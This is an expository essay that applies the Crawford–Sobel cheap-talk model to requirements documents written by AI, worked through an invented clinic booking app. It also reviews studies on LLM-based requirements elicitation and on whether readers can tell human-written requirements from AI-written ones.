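# Can readers trust requirements written by AI? How far the Crawford–Sobel model of cheap talk applies

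## Requirements documents and the ways a message can be credible

A requirements document states what a piece of software must do. Clients use it to settle what they are buying, and developers build from it. For decades a person wrote it, typically a business analyst or project manager who had talked to the client first. Language models now write many of these documents, and readers have little to check them against because they handed over the job of working out what the software should do. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gave economists a model of this situation. It analyses what an informed adviser tells a decision-maker when the two want somewhat different things.

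### Stories, epics and elicitation

Requirements are commonly written as specification sentences, such as "The app shall text each patient the day before an appointment," or as user stories, which follow a fixed template with a role, a goal and a reason. An epic groups related stories or features under one heading. Hymel and Johnson (2025), in *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering*, asked their hired freelancers to provide at least five epics and twenty features per product.

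Take an invented product, a booking app for a small clinic. The clinic's owner has sent a software firm a short brief: patients should be able to book online, and too many of them miss their appointments. The document that comes back includes these stories:

- Epic "Booking": As a patient, I want to see free appointments and book one online, so that I do not have to phone.
- Epic "Booking": As a carer, I want to book for a relative from my own account, so that people who do not use apps can still get an appointment.
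- Epic "Consultations": As a patient, I want to see the doctor by video, so that I do not have to travel for a short visit.

The three stories look equally well founded on the page, but only the online-booking story restates the brief. The carer story doesn't appear in the brief, although the clinic's receptionist takes such calls every day. Nobody asked for the video story either, and it would be expensive to build. The owner doesn't know whether her patients would use it.

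Elicitation is finding out what belongs in the document. Analysts interview the people who have a stake in the system, run workshops, read existing documentation and show prototypes. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ReqElicitGym*, describe four stages of an interview: preparing it, conducting it, recording the answers, and turning them into requirements. The hard part is eliciting tacit knowledge, which people do not pass on because they do not realise they have it or cannot easily put it into words. The receptionist's knowledge about carers is tacit. Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, infer that language models' training text is unlikely to include needs that nobody has spoken or written down.

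Models now do some of the work at nearly every stage. *From Chat to Interview* (2026) describes an attempt to automate the interview. *Collaborative and AI-Supported Requirements Elicitation* (2026) reports on a platform where a model merges contributions from several stakeholders into one structured document. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026), a model helps stakeholders refine their requirements during the session, so that they can approve or correct the wording at once. *Opportunities and Limitations of GenAI in RE* (Hess, Vogelsang and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% of the practitioners surveyed had used generative AI to write specifications and over half had used it for elicitation. The sample was small (about 130 people started the survey and 57 finished it) and mostly European. The survey dates from the winter of 2024–25, so current use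 is probably higher.

How well a model elicits requirements depends a good deal on whether someone has already stated them. In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the transcripts of twelve roughly hour-long interviews at a cybersecurity company. At the best of four settings, the model extracted 22 requirements. These covered everything the interviewees had explicitly asked for, but about six of the 22 matched no explicit request. The researchers then had the model infer unstated requirements from the transcripts and a list of the company's tools, and two of the company's experts judged 75% of these useful on average.

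Models did worse at asking the right questions. Jin and colleagues built 101 website projects, each with a thin opening description and a hidden set of details, and had models interview a simulated client who had those details. The best of seven models uncovered 32% of them, and the models uncovered almost none of the client's preferences about visual style. Newer models may well do better, but a model that writes from a one-paragraph brief without an interview can't ask anyone about carers.

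Mistakes in these documents are now more likely to reach the software, because in spec-driven development a coding agent builds directly from the written specification. According to *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), the agent may fill gaps in the specification with its own assumptions, and the specification is the only thing developers can review before any code exists. The reader of the clinic's document might therefore be the owner, a developer, a coding agent, or an AI judge that scores the document for one of them.

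### Senders, receivers and beliefs

In economists' terms, the document's author is the sender and its reader is the receiver. The state is what the receiver needs to know but doesn't, here which requirements would serve the clinic best. The sender knows something about the state and sends a message. The receiver then acts, for instance by approving a story and paying for it, and the action matters to both of them.

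Before reading, the receiver has a prior belief, which is a probability for each possible state. After reading, she has a posterior belief, which depends on the sender's habits as much as on the words. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 50% chance that carers need to book for relatives. Suppose too that authors like hers write the carer story 90% of the time when a clinic needs it and 30% of the time when it does not. Seeing the story should raise her probability to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%. If such authors include the carer story in the requirements for every booking app, her probability stays at 50%.

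In an equilibrium, the sender does as well as it can given how the receiver responds to each message, and the receiver does as well as she can given what each message reveals about the state. Neither would gain by changing alone, but the outcome isn't necessarily good. In cheap talk, one equilibrium is always babbling, in which the sender's messages have no connection with the truth, the receiver ignores them, and neither has a reason to stop. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call this absurd for people who share a language and have no motive to lie, because listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

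### What makes a message credible

The software firm now has a stake in the decision, because it earns money from every feature it builds. It would like the owner to approve the video story whether or not her patients would use it. The firm knows whether they would. The owner thinks there is a 30% chance that they would, and she will approve the feature if that chance reaches 50%.

The firm could write the story and do nothing more to make it credible. This would be cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defined as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable communication. Costless means that the choice of message does not itself change anyone's payoff, so the sender loses no more by writing a false story than a true one, even if an analyst spends days on the document. The firm would write the video story whether or not the clinic needed the feature, so the owner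 learns nothing from it. Her estimate stays at 30% and she refuses, even if her clinic does need the feature.

The problem there comes from the firm's interests, and cheap talk can work well when the sender has no reason to lie. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a job applicant, Sally, knows her own ability and the employer does not. If Sally would enjoy the demanding job when able and be miserable in it when less able, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless, because it pays better, the employer learns nothing from her claim. A firm that charges a flat fee and cares about satisfying its client is in nearly the same position as Sally in the first case. Crawford and Sobel analyzed the cases in between, where the sender wants the receiver to go somewhat further than is best for the receiver, and found that the sender then reveals only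 a range in which the state lies.

A costly signal is credible because it is more costly for some senders than for others. In *Signaling Games*, Sobel (2007) gives the standard example, which comes from the economist Michael Spence. Employers cannot see ability, but they can see education, and if study is easier for able workers, there can be a level of education that only they find worth reaching. A firm could send a similar signal by offering a guarantee. If the firm makes 10,000 on the video feature, it could promise to pay the owner 15,000 if hardly anyone uses it, which happens 10% of the time when the need is real and 90% of the time when it is not. The firm then expects to clear 8,500 if the need is real and to lose 3,500 if it is not, so it makes the offer only when the need is real, and the owner can believe it. Lavish printing would not be credible in this way, because its cost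 and the firm's 10,000 gain are the same whether or not the need is real.

The firm may hold evidence, such as a phone log that records every patient who asked for a video appointment. In verifiable disclosure, the sender can withhold such evidence but cannot fake it. Sobel compares this to playing the piano for a listener, since a pianist can prove that she is at least as good as her performance but cannot prove that she is no better. If the owner knows that the log exists, she will treat the firm's silence as a bad sign. A firm with an excellent log will show it. A firm with a good log would then look worse than it is if it stayed silent, so it shows its log too. The same reasoning applies to each weaker log in turn, until only a firm with the weakest log might stay silent. The owner therefore approves the feature exactly when she needs it. This result requires that she know the firm has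 evidence, and that every firm, whatever its log shows, want to move her belief in the same direction.

Persuasion with commitment, which economists call Bayesian persuasion, needs no evidence of that kind. The sender commits to a reporting rule before learning the truth, and the receiver knows the rule. For example, a firm could publish the questions and pass mark of a patient survey in advance. Suppose that, out of a hundred clinics, the survey reports a need for the feature at all 30 that have one and at 30 of the 70 that do not. An owner who receives that report faces even odds that her clinic needs the feature, so she approves it. The firm then sells the feature to 60 clinics, where plain assertion would have sold it to none. The message is credible in that the owner acts on it, but she gains nothing from it on average, because at even odds building and not building are worth the same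 to her.

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) put cheap talk, disclosure and persuasion into a single framework that varies whether the receiver can verify messages and how firmly the sender must stick to its reporting plan. Cheap talk is the case in which the receiver can't verify messages and the sender has no commitment to a plan. In the laboratory game that Frechette (2017) presented, the sender chose a plan for reporting the colour of a ball, and the receiver saw the plan. The sender then learned the colour and could secretly revise the plan, but the original plan still took effect with a set probability.

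In theory, commitment has opposite effects under the two rules. Without checkable evidence, commitment moved the firm from telling the clinic's owner nothing to telling her something. With the phone log, the firm ends up revealing everything if it can't commit. If it could bind itself in advance to stay silent at some clinics with poor logs as well as at those with good ones, the owner would know less, because she could no longer tell from its silence which kind of log her clinic had.

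The word "signalling" causes confusion here because it strictly means costly signalling, as in Spence's model, but is often used more loosely. Sobel and Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, both class cheap talk as a signalling game in which the signal does not affect payoffs, and Crawford and Sobel wrote of a "possibly noisy signal" in their abstract. Their model is still one of cheap talk, so a document is not more believable in it for having been hard to write. It is safer to keep "signal" for messages that are credible because they are costly, and to call the rest "messages".

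### Who wrote it, and is it right?

The owner can ask whether a person or a model wrote the document, which is a question about its provenance. She can also ask whether these are the requirements that would serve her clinic. Requirements engineers call this second check validation. They distinguish it from verification, which Breaux and Singhal describe as checking that the design and code satisfy the requirements. Knowing who wrote the document doesn't tell her whether the requirements are right, and knowing they are right doesn't tell her who wrote it. A hired analyst who never met the receptionist may leave carers out, and a model may include them because many booking apps do.

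The owner's impression of the document is a poor guide to whether it is correct. In their 2025 blind comparison, Hymel and Johnson asked participants how well each document matched their initial idea. A match is useful, but an owner who never thought of carers will not notice that the document omits them. Fluent writing can also mislead her. Breaux and Singhal cite evidence that people trust a text more when it is easier to read, whether or not its information is valid.

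Provenance could still bear on correctness, as the carer story shows. The owner moved from 50% to 75% because authors like hers wrote that story three times as often when the need was real. If she learned that the author was a model that adds carers to every booking app, she would have to go back to 50%. If models and analysts added carers at the same rates, knowing which of them wrote the document would not change her estimate for this story. So provenance matters to her only if human and machine authors differ in their information, their errors or their interests. The question to test is whether they differ in ways that should change how a reader acts. Crawford and Sobel's model is the place to start, because it lets us calculate how much a reader loses when the author's interests differ from hers.

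## The Crawford–Sobel model, step by step

If a firm wants the video feature approved regardless of what the clinic needs, the owner can learn nothing from its cheap talk. Few advisers are that single-minded. A software firm earns more from a larger app, but it would lose the client's goodwill and later business if the app were badly bloated. So it wants the owner to build more when her clinic needs more, but always somewhat more than is best for her. Wolitzky notes that Thomas Schelling saw in 1960 how differently cheap talk works under common and opposed interests, and that Crawford and Sobel set out to study the cases in between.

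### The game

Let the state ω be the proper scope of the clinic's app, squeezed into one number between 0 and 1. At 0 the clinic needs a bare booking page, and at 1 it needs everything such an app could sensibly include. The owner's action a is the scope she approves and pays for, on the same scale. The game runs in four steps:

1. Chance draws ω. The owner knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.
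2. The firm learns ω exactly.
3. The firm sends the owner a document. Its content costs the firm nothing, and the owner cannot check it.
4. The owner approves a scope a, and both receive their payoffs.

The owner's payoff is −(a − ω)² and the firm's is −(a − ω − b)². The owner therefore does best when a = ω, and the firm when a = ω + b, where b is the firm's bias. A bias of 0.04 means the firm always wants an app larger than the right one by four hundredths of the scale. Because the payoffs use squares, doubling an error quadruples the loss.

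Everything except ω is common knowledge. The owner knows b, the firm knows that she knows it, and so on. A 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare compares the sender to a policy adviser. The decision-maker knows the adviser's leanings when she hires him and lacks only the facts.

After reading the document, the owner does best to choose the average of the states that are still possible, because this minimises her expected squared error. If she learns from the document only that ω lies between 0.2 and 0.4, she approves 0.3.

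This version, with a uniform prior and squared losses, is the standard worked example. The 1982 theorems, as restated in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008), also allow other smooth priors and payoffs. They require that each side has a single best action in every state, that this action rises with the state, and that the sender's best action is always higher than the receiver's.

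### Why full honesty unravels

Suppose the firm always states the true scope and the owner always believes it. If the true scope is 0.60 and b is 0.04, she approves 0.60, but the firm wants 0.64, so it does better to write a document for 0.64. An owner who knows the firm's bias expects this and subtracts 0.04, and then the firm does better to write 0.68.

Changing the code doesn't help. If the owner could work out ω exactly from every document, a firm facing ω = 0.60 could send the document it would have sent at 0.64 and get the app it wants. So no equilibrium reveals the state exactly, however small the bias.

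This argument works only if the firm can exaggerate slightly. Wolitzky gives an example where the only possible states are 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. With a bias of 3/16, a sender in state 0 gains by claiming 1/4, because the receiver's action then misses the sender's ideal by 1/16 instead of 3/16. With a bias below 1/8, the smallest lie would overshoot the sender's ideal by more than the truth undershoots it, so full honesty is an equilibrium. Requirements are partly discrete in the same way. Text reminders are either in the app or not, and a firm that wants slightly more work may not want it enough to invent a whole module.

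Vague language can have the same effect on a continuous scale, because it prevents the firm from exaggerating slightly. Suppose the firm can say only "small app" or "large app". If the dividing line were 0.5, the owner would approve 0.25 for "small" and 0.75 for "large". A firm with a bias of 0.04 that saw a true scope of 0.49 would want 0.53, which is closer to 0.75, so it would say "large" and the owner could no longer rely on the words. If the line is at 0.42 instead, the owner approves 0.21 for "small" and 0.71 for "large". At exactly 0.42 the firm wants 0.46, which is 0.25 away from each, so it doesn't mind which word it uses. It prefers "small" below the line and "large" above it, so it has no reason to lie and the owner can believe what it says.

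### Where the cuts fall

An equilibrium with more than two intervals needs the same indifference at every cut. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, who built a test of language models on this game, write out the algebra. Take a cut at t, with an interval of length ℓ below it and one of length ℓ′ above it. The owner approves the midpoint of whichever interval the firm reports, so she approves t − ℓ/2 or t + ℓ′/2. The firm at t wants t + b, and it is indifferent only if this lies halfway between the two:

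t + b = t + (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4, and therefore ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The firm can be fairly precise when the clinic needs little, because nobody suspects it of understating the job. Its reports of a large scope are vague, because a firm that wants more work would be tempted to exaggerate.

The lengths must add up to 1. With N intervals, the first of length ℓ₁, this means that Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1, or

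ℓ₁ = 1/N − 2b(N − 1).

The first interval must have a positive length, so an equilibrium with N intervals exists only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The largest whole number that satisfies this is

N(b) = ⌈−1/2 + (1/2)√(1 + 2/b)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Two intervals require 4b to be less than 1. Once b reaches 1/4, only babbling survives, and the owner approves 0.5 whatever the document contains. The two sides still agree at that point that a clinic with greater needs should have a larger app, but the firm can no longer tell her anything about which kind of clinic she has.

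Wolitzky's proof that the number of intervals is finite doesn't depend on the uniform prior or the quadratic payoffs. For any two actions that occur in an equilibrium, there is a state at which the sender switches from preferring the lower to preferring the higher, and its ideal action there must lie between them. After the lower message, the receiver knows that the state is no higher than this switching point, so her action is no higher than her own ideal there. After the higher message, her action is at least as high as that ideal. Her ideal therefore also lies between the two actions. The sender's and receiver's ideals are at least a minimum distance apart, so the two actions must be too, and only a finite number of actions can fit on the scale.

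### What the bias costs the reader

With a bias of 0.04, at most four intervals are possible (2 × 0.04 × 4 × 3 = 0.96, which is less than 1). Their lengths are 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49, which puts the cuts at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51. Suppose again that the clinic's proper scope is 0.60. The owner learns from the document only that the scope is between 0.51 and 1, so she approves the midpoint, 0.755. This is more than even the firm wanted, which was 0.64, but the next document down would get it 0.345, which is further from 0.64.

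With a bias of 0.12, the model allows at most two intervals, divided at 0.26. The owner approves 0.13 if the firm reports that she needs a small app and 0.63 otherwise. Most clinics fall in the upper interval, so for them the document rules out only the smallest apps.

The reader's loss is the average squared distance between what she approves and what she needs. Within an interval of length ℓ, the average squared distance from the midpoint is ℓ²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability ℓ, so the loss is the sum of ℓ³/12 over all the intervals. Putting in the lengths gives

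loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is the loss from N equal intervals, and the second is the extra loss because the intervals are unequal. For b = 0.04 the terms are 0.0052 and 0.0080, so the loss is 0.0132. For b = 0.12 they are 0.0208 and 0.0144, so the loss is 0.0352. Babbling gives the owner no information and leaves a loss of 1/12, or 0.0833, so even the more biased firm's document removes over half of that loss.

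By the formula, the loss is roughly a third of the bias for any bias up to 1/4, which is a lot for a small disagreement. If the owner let the firm choose the scope, it would choose ω + b and she would lose only b². With a bias of 0.04 that is 0.0016, about an eighth of what she loses by reading the document and deciding for herself. Wolitzky notes that cheap talk differs from delegation in that the receiver cannot commit to a rule for responding to messages. If the firm told the owner the exact scope it wanted, she would subtract 0.04 from it. The firm expects this, so it doesn't tell her.

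The bias doesn't get the firm a larger app on average either. The owner allows for it, so the average scope she approves is 0.5 in every equilibrium, the same as the average proper scope. The firm's expected loss is the owner's loss plus b², so both would be better off if the firm could commit to reporting the proper scope truthfully and be believed.

In their abstract, Crawford and Sobel write that the sender "introduces noise into his signal". This "noise" is vagueness that the sender chooses because the receiver would not believe anything more precise. Nothing random happens to the message. The 1982 model does not include noise in the ordinary sense, such as a firm mishearing the owner or an AI inventing a requirement.

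### When preferences become more similar

The paper's best-known result is that communication improves as the two sides' interests converge. Crawford and Sobel proved that the receiver's expected payoff rises as preferences become more similar, if the two sides coordinate on the equilibrium with the most intervals. The proof requires further assumptions, which the uniform-quadratic case satisfies. For that case, Hasani Balyani and colleagues calculate that the receiver's expected loss falls from 0.0263 at a bias of 0.08, with three intervals, to 0.0033 at a bias of 0.01, with seven. The loss doesn't jump when an interval appears or disappears, because a new interval starts with a length of zero.

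*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) shows that the 1982 paper's theorem on the existence of partition equilibria is correct but that its proof contains false statements. It gives a counterexample to these statements and a corrected proof. Wolitzky places the error in the step showing that if an equilibrium with N intervals exists, so does one with N − 1. The error does not affect the clinic's numbers. In the uniform-quadratic case, this step follows directly from the formula for ℓ₁, since reducing N makes the first interval longer.

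### Which equilibrium to expect

That step also means that the model rarely makes a single prediction. With a bias of 0.04 there are four equilibria:

| Intervals | Cuts | Scopes the owner approves | Owner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | none | 0.5 | 0.0833 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.21, 0.71 | 0.0224 |
| 3 | 0.173, 0.507 | 0.087, 0.340, 0.753 | 0.0135 |
| 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.005, 0.095, 0.345, 0.755 | 0.0132 |

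Most of the benefit comes from moving from babbling to two intervals, and the fourth interval adds almost nothing. Equilibria with more intervals also don't simply subdivide the intervals of those with fewer. With two intervals, the owner learns whether the scope is above 0.42, which she can't always tell with four. For this reason, Chen and colleagues call "most informative equilibrium", the usual label for the equilibrium with the most intervals, misleading.

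Economists usually assume that people will play the equilibrium with the most intervals, because both sides prefer it before the firm learns the state. Chen and colleagues do not find that argument compelling, because the firm knows the state by the time it writes the document and may then prefer a different equilibrium. For example, a firm that sees a proper scope of 0.46 wants 0.50, which it would get from babbling, but with four intervals it gets 0.345.

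Chen and colleagues propose another test, called "no incentive to separate". An equilibrium passes if the sender in the lowest state is at least as happy with the outcome as it would be if the receiver knew the truth. The idea is that a firm suspected of overstating the job should always be able to admit that the clinic needs only the bare minimum. At ω = 0 the firm wants 0.04. If the owner knew the truth, she would approve 0, which is 0.04 too low for the firm. The equilibrium with four intervals gives the firm 0.005, which is only 0.035 too low, so it passes. The equilibrium with three intervals gives 0.087, which is 0.047 too high, so the firm would rather admit the truth and the equilibrium fails. The two-interval and babbling equilibria fail by wider margins. Chen and colleagues proved that only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes, under a regularity condition that the uniform-quadratic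 case meets.

They also supported the test by altering the game slightly. In one version, there is a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and a small chance that the receiver always believes the message. In another, lying costs the sender a little. Among equilibria in which higher states lead to higher messages and higher messages to higher actions, they found that only those that pass the test remain as the alteration shrinks to zero. Wolitzky adds that it isn't clear how much the slight honesty or the ordering of messages would rule out without the other. Still, the case for expecting some communication between the owner and the firm is fairly strong, and whether they communicate at all affects the owner's loss much more than whether there are three intervals or four.

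### What people do in the laboratory

Cai and Wang tested these predictions on students, mostly UCLA undergraduates, in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003, published in a journal in 2006). In each round, a computer drew a secret number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the sender. The sender named a number, or a set of numbers from which the computer picked one at random, and the receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned 110 points for matching the secret number and fewer the further her action was from it. The sender earned 110 when the action equalled the secret number plus d, a gap both players knew. Players never met the same partner twice, so nobody could build a reputation.

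Cai and Wang used four values of d, chosen so that the most informative equilibrium ranged from full honesty to babbling. They measured communication by correlations. Each cell below gives the correlation predicted from that equilibrium, followed by the one they observed.

| Gap d | Most that theory allows | Secret number and message | Message and action | Secret number and action | Receiver's average points |
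|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | full honesty | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 110.0 / 101.8 |
| 1.2 | {1, 3} and {5, 7, 9} | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 95.4 / 93.5 |
| 2 | {1} and {3, 5, 7, 9} | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 | 87.4 / 83.7 |
| 4 | babbling | 0.00 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.54 | 0.00 / 0.21 | 71.6 / 65.8 |

The main prediction held up well. As the gap grew, messages revealed less and receivers relied on them less. Average points were also close to those predicted. But at every gap above 0.5, senders revealed more, and receivers trusted them more, than the theory predicts. At a gap of 4, the messages should have been worthless. Yet when a sender said "5", the secret number averaged 3.25 and in 44% of cases was 1, so a receiver who discounted the message could have learned a good deal from it.

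The extra information didn't help the receivers, because they discounted the messages too little. At a gap of 4 they averaged 65.8 points, while a receiver who ignored every message and always chose 5 could have expected 71.6. The senders earned 36.9 points, above the predicted 29.5. Similarly, an owner might learn something true from a heavily biased firm's document and still end up worse off than if she had never read it.

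Practice didn't remove the pattern. Cai and Wang found no clear learning in a 31-round session with a gap of 4. They also tried giving senders imperfect information about the secret number. This should have weakened receivers' trust if they had simply been deferring to an expert, but the results barely changed.

Cai and Wang favor the explanation that people reason only a few steps ahead. Some senders tell the truth, and some receivers believe whatever they hear. Slightly more sophisticated senders exploit these believers by naming the action they want them to take, and receivers who are similarly sophisticated subtract the gap from the message. Cai and Wang could assign about three-quarters of their subjects to a type of this kind. A second model, in which people judge each other correctly but make random mistakes in choosing, also fitted the patterns of communication well, so the experiment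 doesn't settle the cause.

Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese subjects. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, had two senders with privately known preferences send messages to one receiver. These senders also overcommunicated by consistently exaggerating, but their exaggeration grew over time. The stability Cai and Wang saw may therefore depend on the receiver knowing the sender's preferences.

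### What the model assumes

The 1982 results rest on a set of assumptions, and a requirements document could break any of them:

1. The author knows the state exactly. The firm never misunderstands what the clinic needs, so the owner's only problem is what it chooses to leave vague.
2. The author has a definite aim of its own and picks the message that serves it best.
3. The reader knows the size and direction of the author's bias. An owner who doesn't know who or what wrote the document may not know this.
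4. Both sides want more when the state is higher, and the author always wants more than the reader does. The firm that wanted its video feature approved whatever the clinic needed breaks the first half of this.
5. Messages are free, the reader cannot check them, and neither side can commit itself in advance. Guarantees, phone logs and published survey rules all take the owner and the firm outside the model.
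6. The reader knows how authors like this one choose their messages, draws the right conclusion and acts on it. Cai and Wang's receivers fell short here.
7. The state and the action are single numbers. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants only to make a sale, and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller can credibly say which good is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. In the same way, a firm that earns equally from video calls and text reminders could honestly tell the owner which her clinic needs more, even if she could not trust it on the total. Here the one-number model is too pessimistic.
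8. One author sends one message to one reader, once. The owner can't ask a follow-up question, order a second document from a rival or take her next project elsewhere.
9. The two sides coordinate on the equilibrium with the most intervals. Without this, more similar interests make better communication possible but don't guarantee it.

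## Whether readers can tell who wrote the document

If analysts and language models have different biases, the clinic's owner needs to know which wrote her document. She can ask the firm, but its answer is cheap talk too, so it matters whether she can tell from the text.

### One prompt against one hour of work

The most direct test with clients is the blind comparison that Hymel and Johnson published in January 2025. They recruited 50 people who wanted software built. They first looked for volunteers on LinkedIn and, when too few came forward, paid participants through the freelancing site Upwork. Each participant described the product in a web form. Hymel and Johnson gave the description to GPT-4 with a single prompt, and to a freelancer who had one hour to write requirements without AI. The freelancer's hour cost about $100, and GPT-4's answer cost about six cents.

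Each participant then received both documents, titled only "Document 01" and "Document 02", scored how well each matched the original idea from 1 to 10, and guessed whether a human or an AI had written it. GPT-4's documents averaged 8.45 and the freelancers' 7.35, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.002). When Hymel and Johnson sorted the scores by who participants believed had written each document, the supposedly human documents averaged 8.52 and the supposedly AI-written ones 7.38. Participants preferred GPT-4's documents but tended to think the documents they preferred came from humans, which was possible because their guesses had almost nothing to do with who had really written the documents.

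### What an "AI" verdict is worth

Participants said "AI" for 60.5% of GPT-4's documents and 58.1% of the freelancers' documents. The ratio of these two rates, called the likelihood ratio, is only 1.04, so the verdict is weak evidence of who wrote a document. If the owner initially sees a 50% chance that an AI wrote her document and a participant says "AI", she should raise her estimate to 0.605/(0.605 + 0.581), or 51%. If the participant says "human", she should lower it to 49%.

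Hymel and Johnson read their result differently. They report a significant pattern (t = 2.44, p = 0.019) in participants' "ability to distinguish" the documents. They don't say what the test compared, but the percentages imply 43 usable pairs of answers. If ten participants called both documents AI, two called both human, and 31 named one of each, a paired t-test of whether people were right more often about GPT-4's document than about the freelancer's gives the reported t of 2.44. Such a test measures people's readiness to say "AI", which makes them right about one document and wrong about the other, rather than their ability to tell the two apart. On this reconstruction, 16 of the 31 who named one of each were right and 15 were wrong, about what guessing would produce.

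But 43 pairs of answers are too few to rule out a modest ability. On the same reconstruction, the 95% interval for the likelihood ratio runs from about 0.7 to 1.6, so an "AI" verdict could justify moving the owner's probability that AI wrote the document from 50% to anywhere between 40% and 61%.

Familiarity with AI didn't obviously help. Most participants (78%) used AI tools daily. Those who rated their own expertise as intermediate said that AI wrote GPT-4's document 63% of the time, but they said the same of the freelancer's document 68% of the time. Hymel and Johnson credit this group with a significantly higher ability to recognise AI documents because it identified GPT-4's document correctly more often than the freelancer's (63% against 32%).

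The design makes the results harder to interpret. GPT-4's document was always "Document 01". If people score whatever they read first more generously, this order would have raised GPT-4's scores, and if they tend to call the first document human, it would have hidden some of their ability to detect AI writing. The prompt asked GPT-4 for at least 40 user stories, while the job post asked freelancers for at least 20 features. GPT-4 averaged 38 and the freelancers 33, so part of its higher score may reflect a longer list. If some freelancers ignored the instruction not to use AI, the two kinds of document would also have been more alike than Hymel and Johnson assumed.

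Neither the human nor the AI author could ask the client anything. Hymel and Johnson expect that longer exchanges would make authors easier to identify, but they did not test this. Both work for Crowdbotics, which sells requirements tools and paid for the study. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, so the score gap is weak evidence of how a model and an analyst would compare today.

### How much depends on style

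Evaluators with a background in software engineering did no better at identifying the author of single requirements. For *ReqBrain*, Habib, Graziotin and Wagner (2025) fine-tuned a small open model, Zephyr-7b-beta, on requirements people had written for real projects. Four evaluators then judged 136 human-written requirements and 136 from the tuned model, in shuffled order. They labelled 65 of the human-written requirements and 63 of the model's as human-written. Overall, 50.7% of their verdicts were correct.

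Before tuning, the same model was much easier to recognise. In a separate comparison, evaluators judged 136 requirements from the untuned model alongside the tuned model's 136. They took 47.8% of the tuned model's requirements for human work, but only 8.8% of the untuned model's. This batch contained no human-written requirements, although the evaluators thought it did, so it doesn't show how often they would have mistaken human work for AI. If they had done so as often as in the first comparison, an "AI" verdict would raise the probability that the untuned model wrote a requirement from 50% to 64%, and a "human" verdict would lower it from 50% to 16%.

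Much of the change from tuning was in form. The international standard ISO 29148 recommends set sentence patterns and keywords such as "shall". The evaluators rated how well the requirements followed these patterns on a five-point scale. The median was 2 for the untuned model's requirements and 4 for both the tuned model's and the human-written ones. A reader who had learned to recognise the model's requirements by their departures from the standard would have lost that clue after tuning, even though the model still had no information about any particular client.

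Style also varies between models. In *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?*, Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues (2025) had ten models interview a simulated client twice and then write user stories for a summer camp's management system. They ran 50 stories from each model through GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector. The average probability of AI authorship was 80% for Claude 3 Opus, 42.5% for GPT-4 and 19% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Stories that students had written after interviewing a human client averaged 20%, and a set of human-written reference stories averaged 3%. Some models were still easy to detect even though they had the dialogue that Hymel and Johnson left out.

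Quattrocchi and colleagues also found that different students wrote very different sets of stories, while separate runs of one model produced sets that overlapped a good deal. A reader who compared thirty documents from the same model might recognise it by the repetition, but the clinic's owner has only one document.

Some practitioners have recognised that a more recent model had written requirements they were shown. *Adapt the Object to the Subject* (Unterbusch, Frattini and colleagues, 2026) asked 31 practitioners to describe a system they worked on. GPT-5.5 wrote requirements for that system within seconds, and the survey mixed these with requirements from public datasets. The practitioners found GPT-5.5's requirements far closer to their own work. The survey didn't ask who had written them, but some participants remarked that a model had. They may have noticed the style, or that the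 requirements fitted what they had just typed. A client who gets a long document back within a minute has a similar clue that a model wrote it.

### Readers of other texts

Most people do about as badly with other kinds of writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether self-presentations were written by people or AI. They were right 50–52% of the time. It also describes a study in which training raised accuracy on GPT-3 text to only about 55%. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports 2,318 judgments of news texts by 1,054 people, who could not reliably tell human writing from that of any of six models, including small ones.

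Knowing the subject isn't enough to tell who wrote a document either. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed abstracts of machine-learning papers to 33 readers with expertise in the field. Some abstracts were originals, some were rewritten by the small model Llama 3.1 8B, and some were generated by that model from the full paper. The readers judged 3 of the 33 fully generated abstracts and 3 of the 32 originals to be fully generated. They judged 20 of the fully generated abstracts and 14 of the originals to be written entirely by humans.

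Some readers do much better. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) reports on one informed reader who judged 120 introductions to research papers, some written by humans and some by Claude, without knowing the proportions. The reader classified 108 correctly and misjudged six of each kind. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* also cites evidence that people who write with language models every day identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Hymel and Johnson's daily users showed no such skill. This may be because using a chatbot isn't the same as writing with one, or because a list of user stories, each one sentence in a fixed template, gives a reader fewer clues than an essay or a paper's introduction, which has to build an argument.

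### Detectors and current models as readers

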